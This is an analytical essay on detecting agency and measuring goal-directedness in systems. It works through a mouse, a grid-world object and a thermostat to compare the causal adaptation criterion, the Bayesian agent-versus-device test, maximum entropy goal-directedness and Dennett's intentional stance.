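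How quickly the mouse can settle depends on how much it explores. After q drops from 0.9 to 0.1, a mouse that keeps going right gets the cheese about 6 times in 20, down from about 14. That loss is noticeable, but the mouse can only learn that left is better by trying it. A mouse that never tries left will fail the test, and its record will look just like that of a mouse that does not care about cheese.

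The theorem does not cover the period in which the mouse is still learning, because it assumes that agents move straight to the optimal rule after every change. *Emergence of Agency from a Causal Perspective* (Ånestrand, 2024), a master's thesis that Everitt helped to supervise, addresses this gap by analysing how goal-directed behaviour emerges over time in systems that contain learning agents.

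### Leventov's objections

In a comment on the forum post by Kenton and colleagues, Roman Leventov wrote that he did not think they had a valid method for discovering agents from data, partly because people often cannot intervene on a mechanism separately from the variable it governs. If the only evidence about a mechanism comes from watching that variable, he wrote, the mechanism is "purely a product of the modeller's imagination". He would place all three mechanisms in the mouse's brain, as things it has learned. The arrows should then run from the position and the cheese to their mechanisms, since the mouse learns about ice by slipping on it.

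In the mouse's case, this objection seems to confuse the slipperiness of the ice with the mouse's estimate of it. The experimenter can change the slipperiness by spreading sand while the mouse is asleep, and the mouse's estimate adjusts later. A graph that shows every trial separately contains both kinds of arrow. The slipperiness affects where the mouse lands on Monday, and where it lands on Monday affects its rule on Tuesday. The single arrow from p to the rule leaves out the landing, and the preprint derives its graph for a simple repeated game by leaving out such intermediate steps.

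The objection is stronger where there is no equivalent of the bag of sand. A company can watch how recommendations change its users' opinions, but it can hardly reset how people form opinions and then retrain its program to see what happens. Kenton and colleagues themselves advise modellers to be clear about how to measure and set every variable, including mechanisms. Leventov agreed with the advice but thought it contradicted much of the rest of the preprint. It would be fairer to call it a restriction on where the test can be used. People can run the test in a laboratory or a software simulation, but in most other places it is a thought experiment.

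Leventov's comment has no direct reply in the thread, but Everitt's answer to a similar complaint applies to it. After Everitt's "almost irrelevant" remark about discovery algorithms, a reader pointed out that the preprint repeatedly refers to experiments and empirical data. Everitt admitted that he had put it "slightly too strongly". He thought it important that somebody could run the experiment in principle, because that grounds people's thinking even when nobody can run it in practice. This is reasonable, but the result of a thought experiment about a mouse depends on what the person conducting it already believes about mice, so it can expose a muddle in a diagram more easily than it can settle a disagreement about a borderline case.

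Leventov's other main objection is to the assumption that the rule stays fixed during each trial and changes only over the long run. He called this assumption "dangerously ignorant" when applied to agents that can reflect and plan, such as people. Someone who falls badly on the ice may immediately resolve never to cross it again, and other people know he may do this and take it into account. An accurate graph would then need arrows from single events to rules, which are among the arrows that make the algorithm stop with an error.

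Kenton and colleagues could answer that such an event is just one more thing the agent observes. On this view, the man's rule was always "cross unless you have fallen", and the fall did not change it. This saves the formalism, but it can also hide adaptation. Suppose the mouse can smell which side the cheese is on before it moves. Its best rule is then "go towards the smell", whether q is 0.9 or 0.1. When the experimenter moves the cheese from mostly right to mostly left, the mouse switches from going mostly right to going mostly left, but its rule stays the same and the arrow from q disappears. She can still detect the mouse's adaptation by lowering p to 0.25, since its best rule then becomes "go away from the smell". This may not work with a person, because a modeller could write everything the person might ever learn into the rule, and then no change in the world would count as changing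 it.

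## An object on a grid: the Bayesian test of agent against device

The experimenter in the mouse example could change the ice and wait for the mouse to adjust. Often nobody can make such a change, and the only evidence is a record of what something did. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) proposed a test for this situation four years before Kenton and colleagues published theirs. This test also starts from Dennett's idea that one can describe the same system either mechanically or by its goals.

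Orseau and colleagues call a system a device if it is better described by a rule linking inputs to outputs, and an agent if it is better described by a goal. A falling stone is a device because Newton's laws directly give its parabolic path, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the path unexplained. They count as an agent the part of the Go-playing program AlphaGo that proposes moves without looking ahead. It only reacts to the position on the board, but a mechanical description of it is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts its moves well. So a system can count as an agent in this test even if it never plans.

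### Two lists of explanations

The observer draws up a list of devices and a list of agents. Each device is a rule that gives the probability of every possible output after every possible history. Each agent is defined by a goal, a model of the surroundings and an error rate ε. The agent picks a best move with probability 1 − ε and a worse one otherwise, choosing with equal probability among equally good moves. The observer gives every entry a weight, and the weights in each list add up to 1.

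She then works out how probable each list made the moves that she saw, averaging over its entries by weight. Call the result D for the devices and A for the agents. If she thought the two kinds equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D).

Inverse reinforcement learning was already an established technique for inferring goals from behaviour, but it assumes that there is a goal to find. Orseau and colleagues added a competing set of hypotheses in which the object is a device with no goal.

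The odds depend heavily on the weights given to the device rules. In theory, one could list every computable rule and weight each by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the number of bits needed to write it down, so that shorter rules count for more. But the list would then include a general-purpose planner with a goal written into it, which is a device that behaves exactly like an agent. This limits the odds in favour of agency to a level set by the length of the planner. If the planner took 20 bits to write down, the odds could never exceed about a million to one, however long the observer watched.

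Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well, which counts heavily against the disguised planner. They warn that everything may then look like an agent, because the agents in the other list are not penalized for the time they spend planning, and they propose a handicap for agents to compensate. They acknowledge that the answer depends on such choices and call the probability subjective.

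### The verdicts in the grid world

Orseau and colleagues used much shorter lists in their experiments. An object moves up, down, left or right among walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacts only to its last move and what is in the cell ahead, which gives 24 situations and about 280 trillion possible rules. Orseau and colleagues average over these rules, and over imperfect versions of them, with a formula that updates after each move. If the object has made the same move all n times it has been in a situation, the formula gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4) the next time. The agent list has only four goals, one for each balloon.

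The scores in the table are negative logarithms of probability, so a lower score means a better prediction, and a gap of 7 means odds of about 1,000 to 1.

| What the object did | Device score | Agent score | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device, hundreds of millions to 1 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent, about 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent, about 98,000 to 1 |
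| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | device, about 100 billion to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent, about 700 trillion to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device, about 12 to 1 |

The odds follow from the gaps between the scores. For the object that turned at walls, Orseau and colleagues report a final probability that implies odds of only about 30 million to 1. That does not match their scores, but the conclusion is the same either way.

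Some of these results are odd. For example, the test gives a higher probability of being an agent to the object that dawdled on its way to the blue balloon than to the one that went straight to the magenta balloon. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the poor route.

An onlooker might say that the object that turned at walls wanted to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think it stops seeming purposeful once one notices that a short rule describes everything it does. They may be right, but their experiment could not have shown otherwise, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals. The odds of 100 billion to 1 are therefore only against the object heading for a balloon.

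The result for the object that seemed to switch goals depends heavily on which agents and devices are on the lists. Its agent score of 30.3 comes from a version of the test that lets agents switch goals occasionally. When Orseau and colleagues allowed each agent only one goal, the agent score for the same path was 92.1, and the odds were about a trillion to 1 that the object was a device.

The random walk is the only close result, because the agent list includes very careless agents. An agent that picks a worse move about 60% of the time behaves much like a die.

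### A small case: ten steps to the right

A made-up example, small enough to work by hand, shows where such odds come from. An object starts in the bottom left-hand corner of an 11 by 11 grid and walks ten steps right, to the bottom right-hand corner. The observer considers four devices ("always go right", "always go up" and so on) and 121 agents, one for each cell that the object might be trying to reach. At each step, each device or agent follows its rule with probability 0.9 and otherwise makes one of the other three moves.

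This walk has a probability of 0.9^10, about 0.35, under "always go right". It has the same probability under an agent heading for the far corner, because right is the only best move at every step. The two explanations differ only in their starting weights, 1/4 for the device and 1/121 for the agent, so the device is favored by about 30 to 1. The other 120 goals barely change this. If the goal were one cell short of the corner, the last step would be a mistake. If it were higher up in the last column, right and up would be equally good at every step, halving the walk's probability at each of the ten steps.

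Now suppose a wall stands on the bottom edge in the sixth column, halfway along. The object reaches it, goes up one side, across the top and down the other, and continues to the corner. Under "always go right", each move up or down is a slip with a probability of 1 in 30. These moves are sensible for an agent, but the agent explanation doesn't give every step a probability of 0.9, because the object could equally well have started climbing earlier or moved further right before coming down. Where two moves are equally good, each gets 0.45.

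| Height of the wall | Odds |
|---|---|
| no wall | device, about 30 to 1 |
| 1 cell | device, about 1.3 to 1 |
| 2 cells | agent, about 280 to 1 |
| 3 cells | agent, about 100,000 to 1 |

A detour of one cell is not enough to overcome the device explanation's initial advantage. Each further cell of wall multiplies the odds in favor of an agent by about 365. It adds one move up and one move down, of which one is 27 times as probable under the agent explanation (0.9 against 1/30) and the other 13.5 times, because the 0.9 is split in half at that step.

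However, the observer's device list may be incomplete. Suppose she adds a fifth device, "keep a wall on your right-hand side", counting the edge of the grid as a wall. An object following this rule moves right along the bottom with the edge on its right. When it meets the three-cell wall, it turns up, keeps the wall on its right across the top and down the other side, and continues along the bottom. The observed object took this path, so the new device gets the full 0.9 for every step. With five devices weighted 1/5 each, the odds change from 100,000 to 1 in favour of an agent to about 3,000 to 1 in favour of a device. The second figure is 121 × 128 / 5, where 128 comes from the seven steps with two equally good moves.

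Seeing the object repeat the same walk would further favour the device hypothesis, since the agents in the list have no reason to take the same route every time when several are equally good. A real animal might repeat a route from habit, and the test would count this against its being an agent. An observer who can interfere could tell agent from device faster by putting the object halfway up the right-hand edge. It will go down if it is heading for the bottom right-hand corner and up if it is keeping a wall on its right.

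### The rock that blocks a pipe

Kenton and colleagues made two objections to the 2018 test. The first is that describing very simple behaviour in terms of a goal cannot compress it. If a mouse only ever goes left or right, "it goes right" is already about as short as a description can be. In Bayesian terms, "always go right" and "wants the cheese, which is usually on the right" make the same prediction on every trial, so even a thousand trials would not change the odds between them.

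The other objection is that the test depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to fit a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, so Kenton and colleagues think the test may classify it as an agent, although it fails their own criterion.

I think the rock is a slightly unfair example. A rock stays where it is, and no device rule could be shorter than "stay put". The objection works only if the observer treats the rock's size as its output. Suppose she distinguishes 100 sizes, one of which fits the pipe. Her device hypotheses are the 100 fixed sizes, all equally likely, and her only agent hypothesis is an agent that aims to block the pipe and gets the size right with probability 0.9. When she finds that the rock fits, the odds are 90 to 1 that it is an agent, which is absurd.

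Repeating the test in changed environments quickly corrects this. She moves the rock to a pipe of a different width, and its size stays the same. This was certain if the rock is a device, and had a probability of about 1 in 990 if it is an agent. The odds are now 11 to 1 that the rock is a device, and after a third pipe they are about 11,000 to 1. Changing the environment also helps with the mouse. Once the cheese has moved to the left and the mouse has had time to find out, each trial on which it goes left makes "wants the cheese" nine times more likely relative to "always go right", if both have an error rate of 0.1. After three such trials the odds are 729 to 1.

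So testing the system in changed environments answers both objections, as long as the observer holds the goal fixed. If she can say that the rock wanted to block the first pipe but let water through the second, the agent explanation fits any outcome. The system also needs time to adapt, as in the adaptation criterion. Under these conditions, the Bayesian test is close to a version of that criterion with odds instead of a yes or no.

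Work on inverse reinforcement learning supports the idea that variety matters. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that, in its setting, observing one expert in one environment is not enough to identify the expert's reward, but observing experts with the same reward in two sufficiently different environments is. The result also covers a single expert who adapts as the environment changes. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner choose the environments, and finds that the number needed grows only logarithmically with the required precision. These results assume that the expert has a goal, so they help an observer identify that goal but not determine whether one exists.

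A deeper difficulty comes from the freedom to invent goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) proved in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some combination of a goal and an imagined environment. Their proof builds an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step as long as the system does exactly what the policy would do. After a single departure, success is permanently impossible. The policy is therefore certain to succeed eventually, and every other policy has some chance of failing. In this sense, the rock can be described as perfectly rational, with the goal of being exactly the size it is, whatever the pipe.

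In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), they conclude that every system can be interpreted in terms of goals and beliefs, if only trivially, and usually in many ways. They think this casts doubt on the 2018 test's assumption that agents and non-agents can in principle be told apart. Simon McGregor, one of the critics, also co-wrote the 2018 paper.

The theorem is a bigger problem for the test's terminology than for its odds. The goal in the proof contains a copy of the policy, so its description is at least as long as the policy's, and an observer who gives shorter descriptions more weight will not prefer it to the plain device rule. But the odds then come from the observer's preference for short goals, not from a discovery that some systems have goals and others have none.

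Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, suggest counting how many goals fit a policy. They draw a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. A policy's score is how much more likely this procedure is to produce it than choosing a policy at random, so a policy that suits only one contrived goal scores low. To estimate the score, they trained a classifier on 10,000 small random problems to tell solved policies from random ones. The most useful clue was whether the policy chose to stay in the same state, which random policies did more often. They report some encouraging results with a language model, but it is much less clear whether the approach carries over to larger systems.

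### Measuring goal-directedness by degrees

Another response was to drop the two lists. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposed a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, which measures how much better one can predict a system's decisions by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. MacDermott and Everitt had also worked on the adaptation criterion, and the new score corrects what they now saw as faults in it. The criterion gives only a yes or no, and the answer can depend on how one draws the situation. If someone draws the mouse's situation without mechanism variables, the 2022 algorithm finds no agent. This is close to Carey's complaint about dividing up the variables.

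To calculate the score, one picks a decision and a utility function, U. For every level of average utility that is possible, one finds the most random policy that achieves it. The randomness avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does. For a single decision, such a policy chooses each option d with a probability proportional to

exp(β × expected utility of d),

where β measures how rational the system is. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it settles on the best option. One then picks the β that best predicts what the system really does, and compares the prediction with an even guess:

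MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(D | what the system observes) − log(1/n) ) ].

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the model of it, n is the number of options, and the sum runs over all decisions D.

A mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best model of the mouse gives that move a probability of 0.8, so its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. An even guess has a log-probability of log(1/2) = −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a goal-directedness of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. So does a mouse that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this, since such consistent avoidance is unlikely to be an accident, and mention that one could add a minus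 sign in these cases.

Doubling all the utilities does not change the score, and the score is zero for anything the system's decisions cannot affect. A rock with only one option scores log 1 = 0. But if the modeller again treats size as a choice among 100 options and looks at one pipe, the rock scores log 100, about 4.6, the highest possible score. The measure avoids the problem only when the modeller does not treat the rock as having a choice.

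MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in a simulated 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The system starts in the top left corner and earns 10 points in the goal square at the top right, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 anywhere else. Wind pushes it up an extra square 30% of the time. They scored each policy twice, once using the real rewards and once using a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the policy.

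The first experiment tested increasingly random policies. With random moves 10% of the time, the score was 2.4 for the real rewards and 26.1 for the best utility function that the network found. At 50% these had fallen to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 90% both were close to zero. The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 probably arose because π_β avoids serious mistakes more than minor ones, whereas these policies were just as likely to make a mistake next to the cliff as anywhere else. Orseau and colleagues assume that mistakes are equally likely everywhere, so the two tests could disagree about the same error-prone agent.

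In the second experiment every policy was optimal, but MacDermott and colleagues made the goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to four. The score for the real rewards fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, before rising slightly to 18.9 for the largest goal. They explain that doing well on an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score for the best utility function stayed between 32 and 36, because the policy always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked like that of a system that wanted only those squares.

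A low score can therefore mean that a system is not trying, that it is trying and failing, or that the task is too easy to show whether it is trying. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) addresses the last case by reporting two numbers. The first measures how close the system comes to the best achievable chance of reaching the goal, and the second measures how much the system could have affected the outcome. The second number determines how much confidence to place in the first. To separate trying from ability, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), which Everitt also worked on, measures what a system can do on each part of a task, then how much of that ability it uses on the whole task. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance, so a system that fails the task can still be fully goal-directed.

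MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the main weakness of maximum entropy goal-directedness is that it describes behaviour only in the conditions the system has met. Two nearly identical policies that differ in their first move may spend their time in different parts of the world and get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying the measure to changed environments, which might distinguish a system's real goal from something that merely correlated with it, but they leave this to future work. The measure also requires more than a record of behaviour, because researchers must be able to run other policies in the same environment to find out what those policies would have achieved.

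### The eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such score can be an objective property of a system, because it shows only how well a particular formal model fits the system. They support this with variations on the mouse example.

In one of these there is no cheese, so wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They object that the mouse then counts as goal-directed towards cheese, or at least as no less so than any other mouse. This objection seems weak to me. Every possible mouse scores zero, and MacDermott and colleagues read the score as the amount of evidence, so a zero means that this situation provides none.

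Another variation replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If all that matters is ending up in the hole, the score is zero again. But if the modeller counts falling in from the left and falling in from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that always goes left can score 0.69, so here the score does depend on the modeller's choice of outcomes. MacDermott and colleagues concede that this choice matters in general. Every deterministic policy gets the maximum score if the modeller measures its goal-directedness towards its own actions, so they advise against scoring a language model on the text it produces.

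Their strongest argument concerns how finely one describes a goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger, and it may want the cheese now or for later. If all of these goals lead to the same behaviour in the box, no score can separate them. An experimenter can separate some of them by offering bread or by feeding the mouse beforehand, but there is always a finer distinction that she has not tested. There may still be a fact about what the mouse wants. Physicists never measure a length exactly either, and they do not conclude that length is a matter of opinion. But a claim about the mouse's goal can be no more precise than the experiments that support it.

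They also imagine two mice that watch each other. The best decision for each depends on what the other will do, and the methods for working this out become too slow as the number of possible decisions grows. This is a practical objection to the measure, which can still be objective even when it is hard to compute.

They think looking inside the system does not help. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They take this as a sign that systems do not store their goals in any one recognisable form. This is weak evidence, since sorting data points into two groups is hardly a goal in the sense that matters here.

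Rajcic and Søgaard would rather put systems into realistic simulations and watch what they do, without attributing goals to them. They accept the scores as practical tools if people state the assumptions. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) also draws on Dennett but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. On Dennett's view, if describing a system as an agent is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining what it does, that is good evidence that it really is one.

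For an observer who can only watch, this dispute matters less than what the record contains. Suppose she has recorded a mouse for a year, and it found its cheese on the right on most nights. She can rule out that it moves at random, and she can predict quite well where it will go tomorrow. If the cheese happened to be on the left for a month, and the mouse changed sides a few nights after it moved, she also has good evidence against "always go right". But if the keeper moved a warm lamp along with the cheese each time, this mouse could be like the second mouse on the ice, which cared only about warmth. To find out, she would have to move the lamp and leave the cheese where it was.

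## A thermostat whose heater starts to cool: the design process and the intentional stance

People have to infer a mouse's goals from its behavior, but they can open a thermostat and see how it works. *The Road to Wanting*, part of the online companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the simplest kind, which uses two thin strips of different metals welded together. Heat makes one metal expand more than the other, so the pair bends and trips the heater's switch. Because people can see the whole mechanism, those who disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent must disagree about what an agent is.

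Suppose a thermostat's owner sets it to 20 degrees Celsius on a day when it is 10 degrees outside. Every ten minutes the room loses a tenth of the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the heater, if it is on, adds 2 degrees. The thermostat takes a reading every ten minutes and turns the heater on if the reading is below 20 and off otherwise. A room that starts at 18 degrees reaches 19.2 after ten minutes and 20.3 after twenty. The heater then goes off, the room cools to 19.3, and the heater comes on again. The temperature soon alternates between about 19.5 and 20.5.

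Kenton and colleagues imagine changing the heater so that it cools the room. Suppose an electrician rewires it to remove 2 degrees every ten minutes instead of adding them. The room is at 19.5 degrees, so the thermostat turns the heater on. The next reading is 16.6, which is still below 20, so the heater stays on. The room is at 11.5 degrees after half an hour and 5.7 after an hour, and it is heading for −10. With the heater unplugged, the room would have settled at 10 degrees, so the thermostat is now much worse than no thermostat.

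By the adaptation criterion, the thermostat is not an agent. The rewiring is a mechanism intervention because it lasts. It also changes the best policy, since leaving the heater off would now be better than turning it on. But the thermostat's rule would still be "on below 20" even after a hundred winters.

### Reacting to a reading and changing the rule

The thermostat does respond to its surroundings in one sense. If the temperature outdoors falls from 10 degrees to 4, a room at 20 loses 1.6 degrees every ten minutes instead of 1, and the heater runs about 80% of the time instead of half. Only the readings have changed, and the rule is still the same, though someone who recorded only the running time might report that the thermostat had adapted to the winter. In a game graph, this response is an ordinary arrow from the reading to the switch, but the criterion requires an arrow into the rule.

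For the founders of cybernetics, reacting to readings was enough. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". By negative feedback they meant signals from the goal that hold back outputs that would otherwise overshoot it. *The Birth of Cybernetics* traces the idea to Wiener's and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a machine that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The machine was not a success, but working on it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one.

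A comparison with a timer shows why the idea is attractive. A timer that runs the heater for half of every hour also keeps the room at about 20 degrees when it is 10 outside. When it is 4 outside, the room with the timer falls to about 14, while the room with the thermostat stays close to 20. The thermostat's rule works from any starting temperature and in a wide range of weather, and nobody had to list the conditions in advance.

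After the rewiring, however, the feedback is positive, because a low reading turns on the cooling, which lowers the reading further. Rosenblueth and colleagues wrote that positive feedback adds to the input signals and does not correct them. On their account, the thermostat therefore behaves purposefully before the electrician's visit but not after it, even though the electrician never touched the thermostat. Purpose, on this view, belongs to the whole loop of thermostat, heater and room. The adaptation criterion classifies the thermostat the same way before and after the visit, because it concerns how the thermostat's rule would respond to such a change.

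LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026), in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*, show that a system can react to a signal without reacting usefully. They compare two simulated controllers that receive a random yes-or-no challenge and have to produce the matching response. The signal passes through a sensor, an internal channel and an actuator, which make errors 10%, 5% and 10% of the time. One controller passes the signal on unchanged and succeeds in 78.8% of trials. The other is identical except that it reverses every action, and it succeeds in 21.2%.

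They measure the causal information in each link by setting its input at random and checking how reliably the output follows. In both controllers, the three links carry about 0.53, 0.71 and 0.53 bits. They prove that a controller can do better than chance at such a task only if every link carries a minimum amount of information, which is about 0.25 bits for a success rate of 78.8%. The theorem holds only when the challenges are unpredictable and no other route leads from the challenge to the response. So this kind of regulation requires causal information, but the reversing controller has just as much of it as the useful one.

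The thermostat with the rewired heater is much like the reversing controller. An experimenter who warmed and cooled its metal strip by hand would find that it responds as much as before. LuValle and colleagues conclude that causal coupling alone does not measure agency. Their method changes single signals and leaves each controller's policy unchanged, so it cannot show whether a controller would change its policy after its actions started to do harm.

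### The thermostat together with its designers

Kenton and colleagues add that if the designers had known about the change to the heater, they would probably have designed the thermostat differently. They therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. One could test this. Suppose a firm designs a new thermostat every year, and from now on every building has a cooling unit and is in a climate where it is 30 degrees outside. The firm's next model will probably turn the unit on when the room is above 20 degrees. With the same numbers as before, that model will keep the room between about 19.5 and 20.5 degrees.

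They call it "an important insight" that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. That process explains why the rule is "on below 20" and not "on above 20", which the wiring diagram leaves out. The designers chose the rule because they knew the heater would warm the room. If a bent scrap of metal happened to fall across a heater's contacts and turned it on in cold weather, it would do the same job, but nobody would have put it there to keep the room warm.

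This wider test lets in almost anything that people make for a purpose. A carpenter cuts a doorstop to fit the gap under a door and would have cut a thicker one for a wider gap, so the doorstop together with its carpenter is an agent. Even the rock in the pipe passes if a plumber chose it because it fitted. In these cases the test shows only that a person who adapts to consequences was involved, which nobody doubted. Unlike the cybernetic account, it also misses an important difference between a doorstop and a thermostat, which goes on correcting the temperature for years after its designers have finished with it.

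The goal identified by the wider test also depends on which variables the modeller includes. Designers seldom care about a particular room for its own sake. Suppose the model includes the firm's sales. The experimenter makes sales independent of how well the thermostats work, perhaps by giving the firm a fixed contract, and then replaces the heaters with coolers. If the firm no longer redesigns the thermostat, sales were the goal and temperature was only a means. If the modeller leaves sales out, temperature becomes the goal because it is the last variable in the chain. So the model yields the purpose that most people would ascribe to a thermostat, keeping the room at 20 degrees, only if it leaves out later variables such as sales.

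To a large extent, then, the verdict does move the question to the designers. That doesn't lead to an endless regress, because the designers pass the test without needing designers of their own. They change their plans when told that heaters now cool. This seems to explain correctly where the thermostat's purpose came from, but it gives no reason to think that the thermostat has a purpose of its own. Organisms are a harder case, since they have no designers who could pass the test.

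### A controller that checks its own heater

An engineer could give the thermostat a little of the designers' ability to adapt. Suppose the heater is a heat pump with two control wires, A and B. A current in wire A warms the room by 2 degrees every ten minutes, and a current in wire B cools it by the same amount. The electrician swaps the wires. The ordinary thermostat uses only wire A. The engineer's controller also starts with wire A when the reading is below 20, but it stores the previous reading and switches wires if the room has become colder since then.

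| Minutes after the swap | Ordinary thermostat | Controller that checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| 20 | 13.9 | 17.9 |
| 30 | 11.5 | 19.1 |
| 40 | 9.4 | 20.2 |
| 50 | 7.4 | 19.2 |
| 60 | 5.7 | 20.3 |

A draught from an open window can make the controller switch wires when it should not, but the room then cools faster and the controller switches back at the next reading. Control theorists call the general problem "unknown control direction" and have studied it since a 1983 paper by the mathematician Roger Nussbaum, usually with much more refined methods than this one.

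This controller passes the test that the ordinary thermostat fails. Its settled rule changes from "wire A when it is cold" to "wire B when it is cold" after the swap, so there is an arrow from the pump's mechanism to the rule. As with the mouse, the experimenter then cuts variables off from their effects. If she makes the pump blow its air outside the building, the room cools towards 10 degrees and the controller keeps switching between the wires, however they are connected. Its rule no longer responds to the wiring, so the pump is only a means. The rule also responds if she reverses how the temperature reading reacts to heat, but not if she disconnects both wires. The choice of wire is therefore a decision and the temperature reading is a utility. Strictly, the goal is the reading and not the room's actual temperature, so if the sensor reads 5 degrees too high, the controller will keep the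 room at 15 and never correct the error.

One could object that the new controller also follows a fixed rule, "change wires if the room got colder". The same difficulty came up with the man who falls on the ice, and here it depends on how the modeller divides up time. The choice of wire is a policy that changes between rounds if a round of the test is one ten-minute interval, but not if a round is the controller's whole working life. On either description, the new controller can respond to the same cold reading with a different wire, depending on whether the room has been getting colder, while the ordinary thermostat always responds to it in the same way.

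The new controller can adapt to only a narrow range of changes. It would be no use if the pump started to work only at night. It is an agent in how it keeps the room at 20 degrees, but it cannot question that target, which the owner sets. The test counts both this controller and a person as agents, and it does not measure the range of changes each could cope with.

### Dennett and the thermostat

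In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett used that term for systems whose behaviour people can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. In *True Believers* (1981), he compares this method of prediction, the intentional stance, with two others. In the physical stance, one predicts what a thing will do from its composition and the laws of physics. In the design stance, one assumes that it will work as designed, which is how people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the intentional stance, one treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to further those wants.

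He holds that any system whose behaviour this strategy reliably and abundantly predicts really is a believer, and that there is nothing more to being one. The strategy works on people, on most animals and to some extent on thermostats. One can predict that a thermostat will turn off the boiler as soon as it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. But he calls the thermostat "as degenerate a case of intentional system as could conceivably hold our attention". At most it has about half a dozen beliefs, and even crediting it with those is too generous, because it has no concept of heat. With a different sensor and a different output, the same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

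Dennett does exclude some things, such as the lectern in a lecture room. One could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, and this correctly predicts that it will stay put. But people already knew that it would, and they made up the beliefs to fit.

Dennett also denies that attributing beliefs is merely a matter of the observer's interpretation. An engineer can predict a thermostat without mentioning beliefs, and Martians with unlimited skill in physics could predict people in the same way. But if they calculated every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he placed an order, they would miss that countless other movements would have had the same effect on the market. That pattern is real, whether or not anyone looks for it. Similarly, on a smaller scale, a thermostat could use either a metal strip or a microchip to keep the room at 20 degrees.

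The rewired heater is also a problem for the intentional stance. Dennett attributes to a system all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. If someone watched another person load a gun, for example, we wouldn't believe his claim that he didn't know it was loaded. After a winter in which the room got colder whenever the heater came on, a rational agent that wanted 20 degrees would leave it off, but the thermostat still turns it on. The observer can still predict this by attributing to the thermostat a belief that heaters heat, which no amount of evidence will change. But Dennett requires a special explanation for every false belief, and the only one here is that the thermostat cannot learn, so she would do better to return to the design stance.

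Dennett's approach is very close to the adaptation criterion. In the repeated version of the test, a system "knows" about a change once it has had long enough to respond to it, which is roughly Dennett's rule about exposure. But Dennett places thermostats and people on a continuous scale, and counts the rewired heater as one failed prediction against thousands of good ones. Under the criterion, that failure is enough to show that the thermostat is not an agent.

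Dennett's intentional stance and the adaptation criterion also differ over the controller that checks its own heater. Dennett imagines a thermostat whose makers give it an eye to recognise shivering people, an ear, enough geography to infer that it is probably cold in Winnipeg in December, and the job of buying its own fuel. The more they add, the fewer other jobs the device could do. If it were moved to different surroundings, it would "notice, in effect" and change its internal state to suit them. So Dennett, too, expects a sophisticated system to be able to adapt, but he describes this ability as arriving gradually along with much else. The controller with two wires can adapt without having the rest, and it could still run a water tank. Dennett would presumably put it next to the ordinary thermostat at the bottom of his scale, while the adaptation criterion treats the two differently.

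Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, wanted a stricter rule. He thought it legitimate to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if this brings together episodes that have nothing else in common. If an animal waves its tentacles whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, the chemical is enough to explain the behaviour, without a desire for food. If an animal gets food in many different ways, after many different cues, only food connects the episodes. Thermostats fail this "unity condition" because they have one kind of input and one kind of output. The controller with two wires does slightly better, since it has two outputs whose common feature is that each warmed the room at the time. But a single mechanical sentence still covers everything it does, so it would probably fail too.

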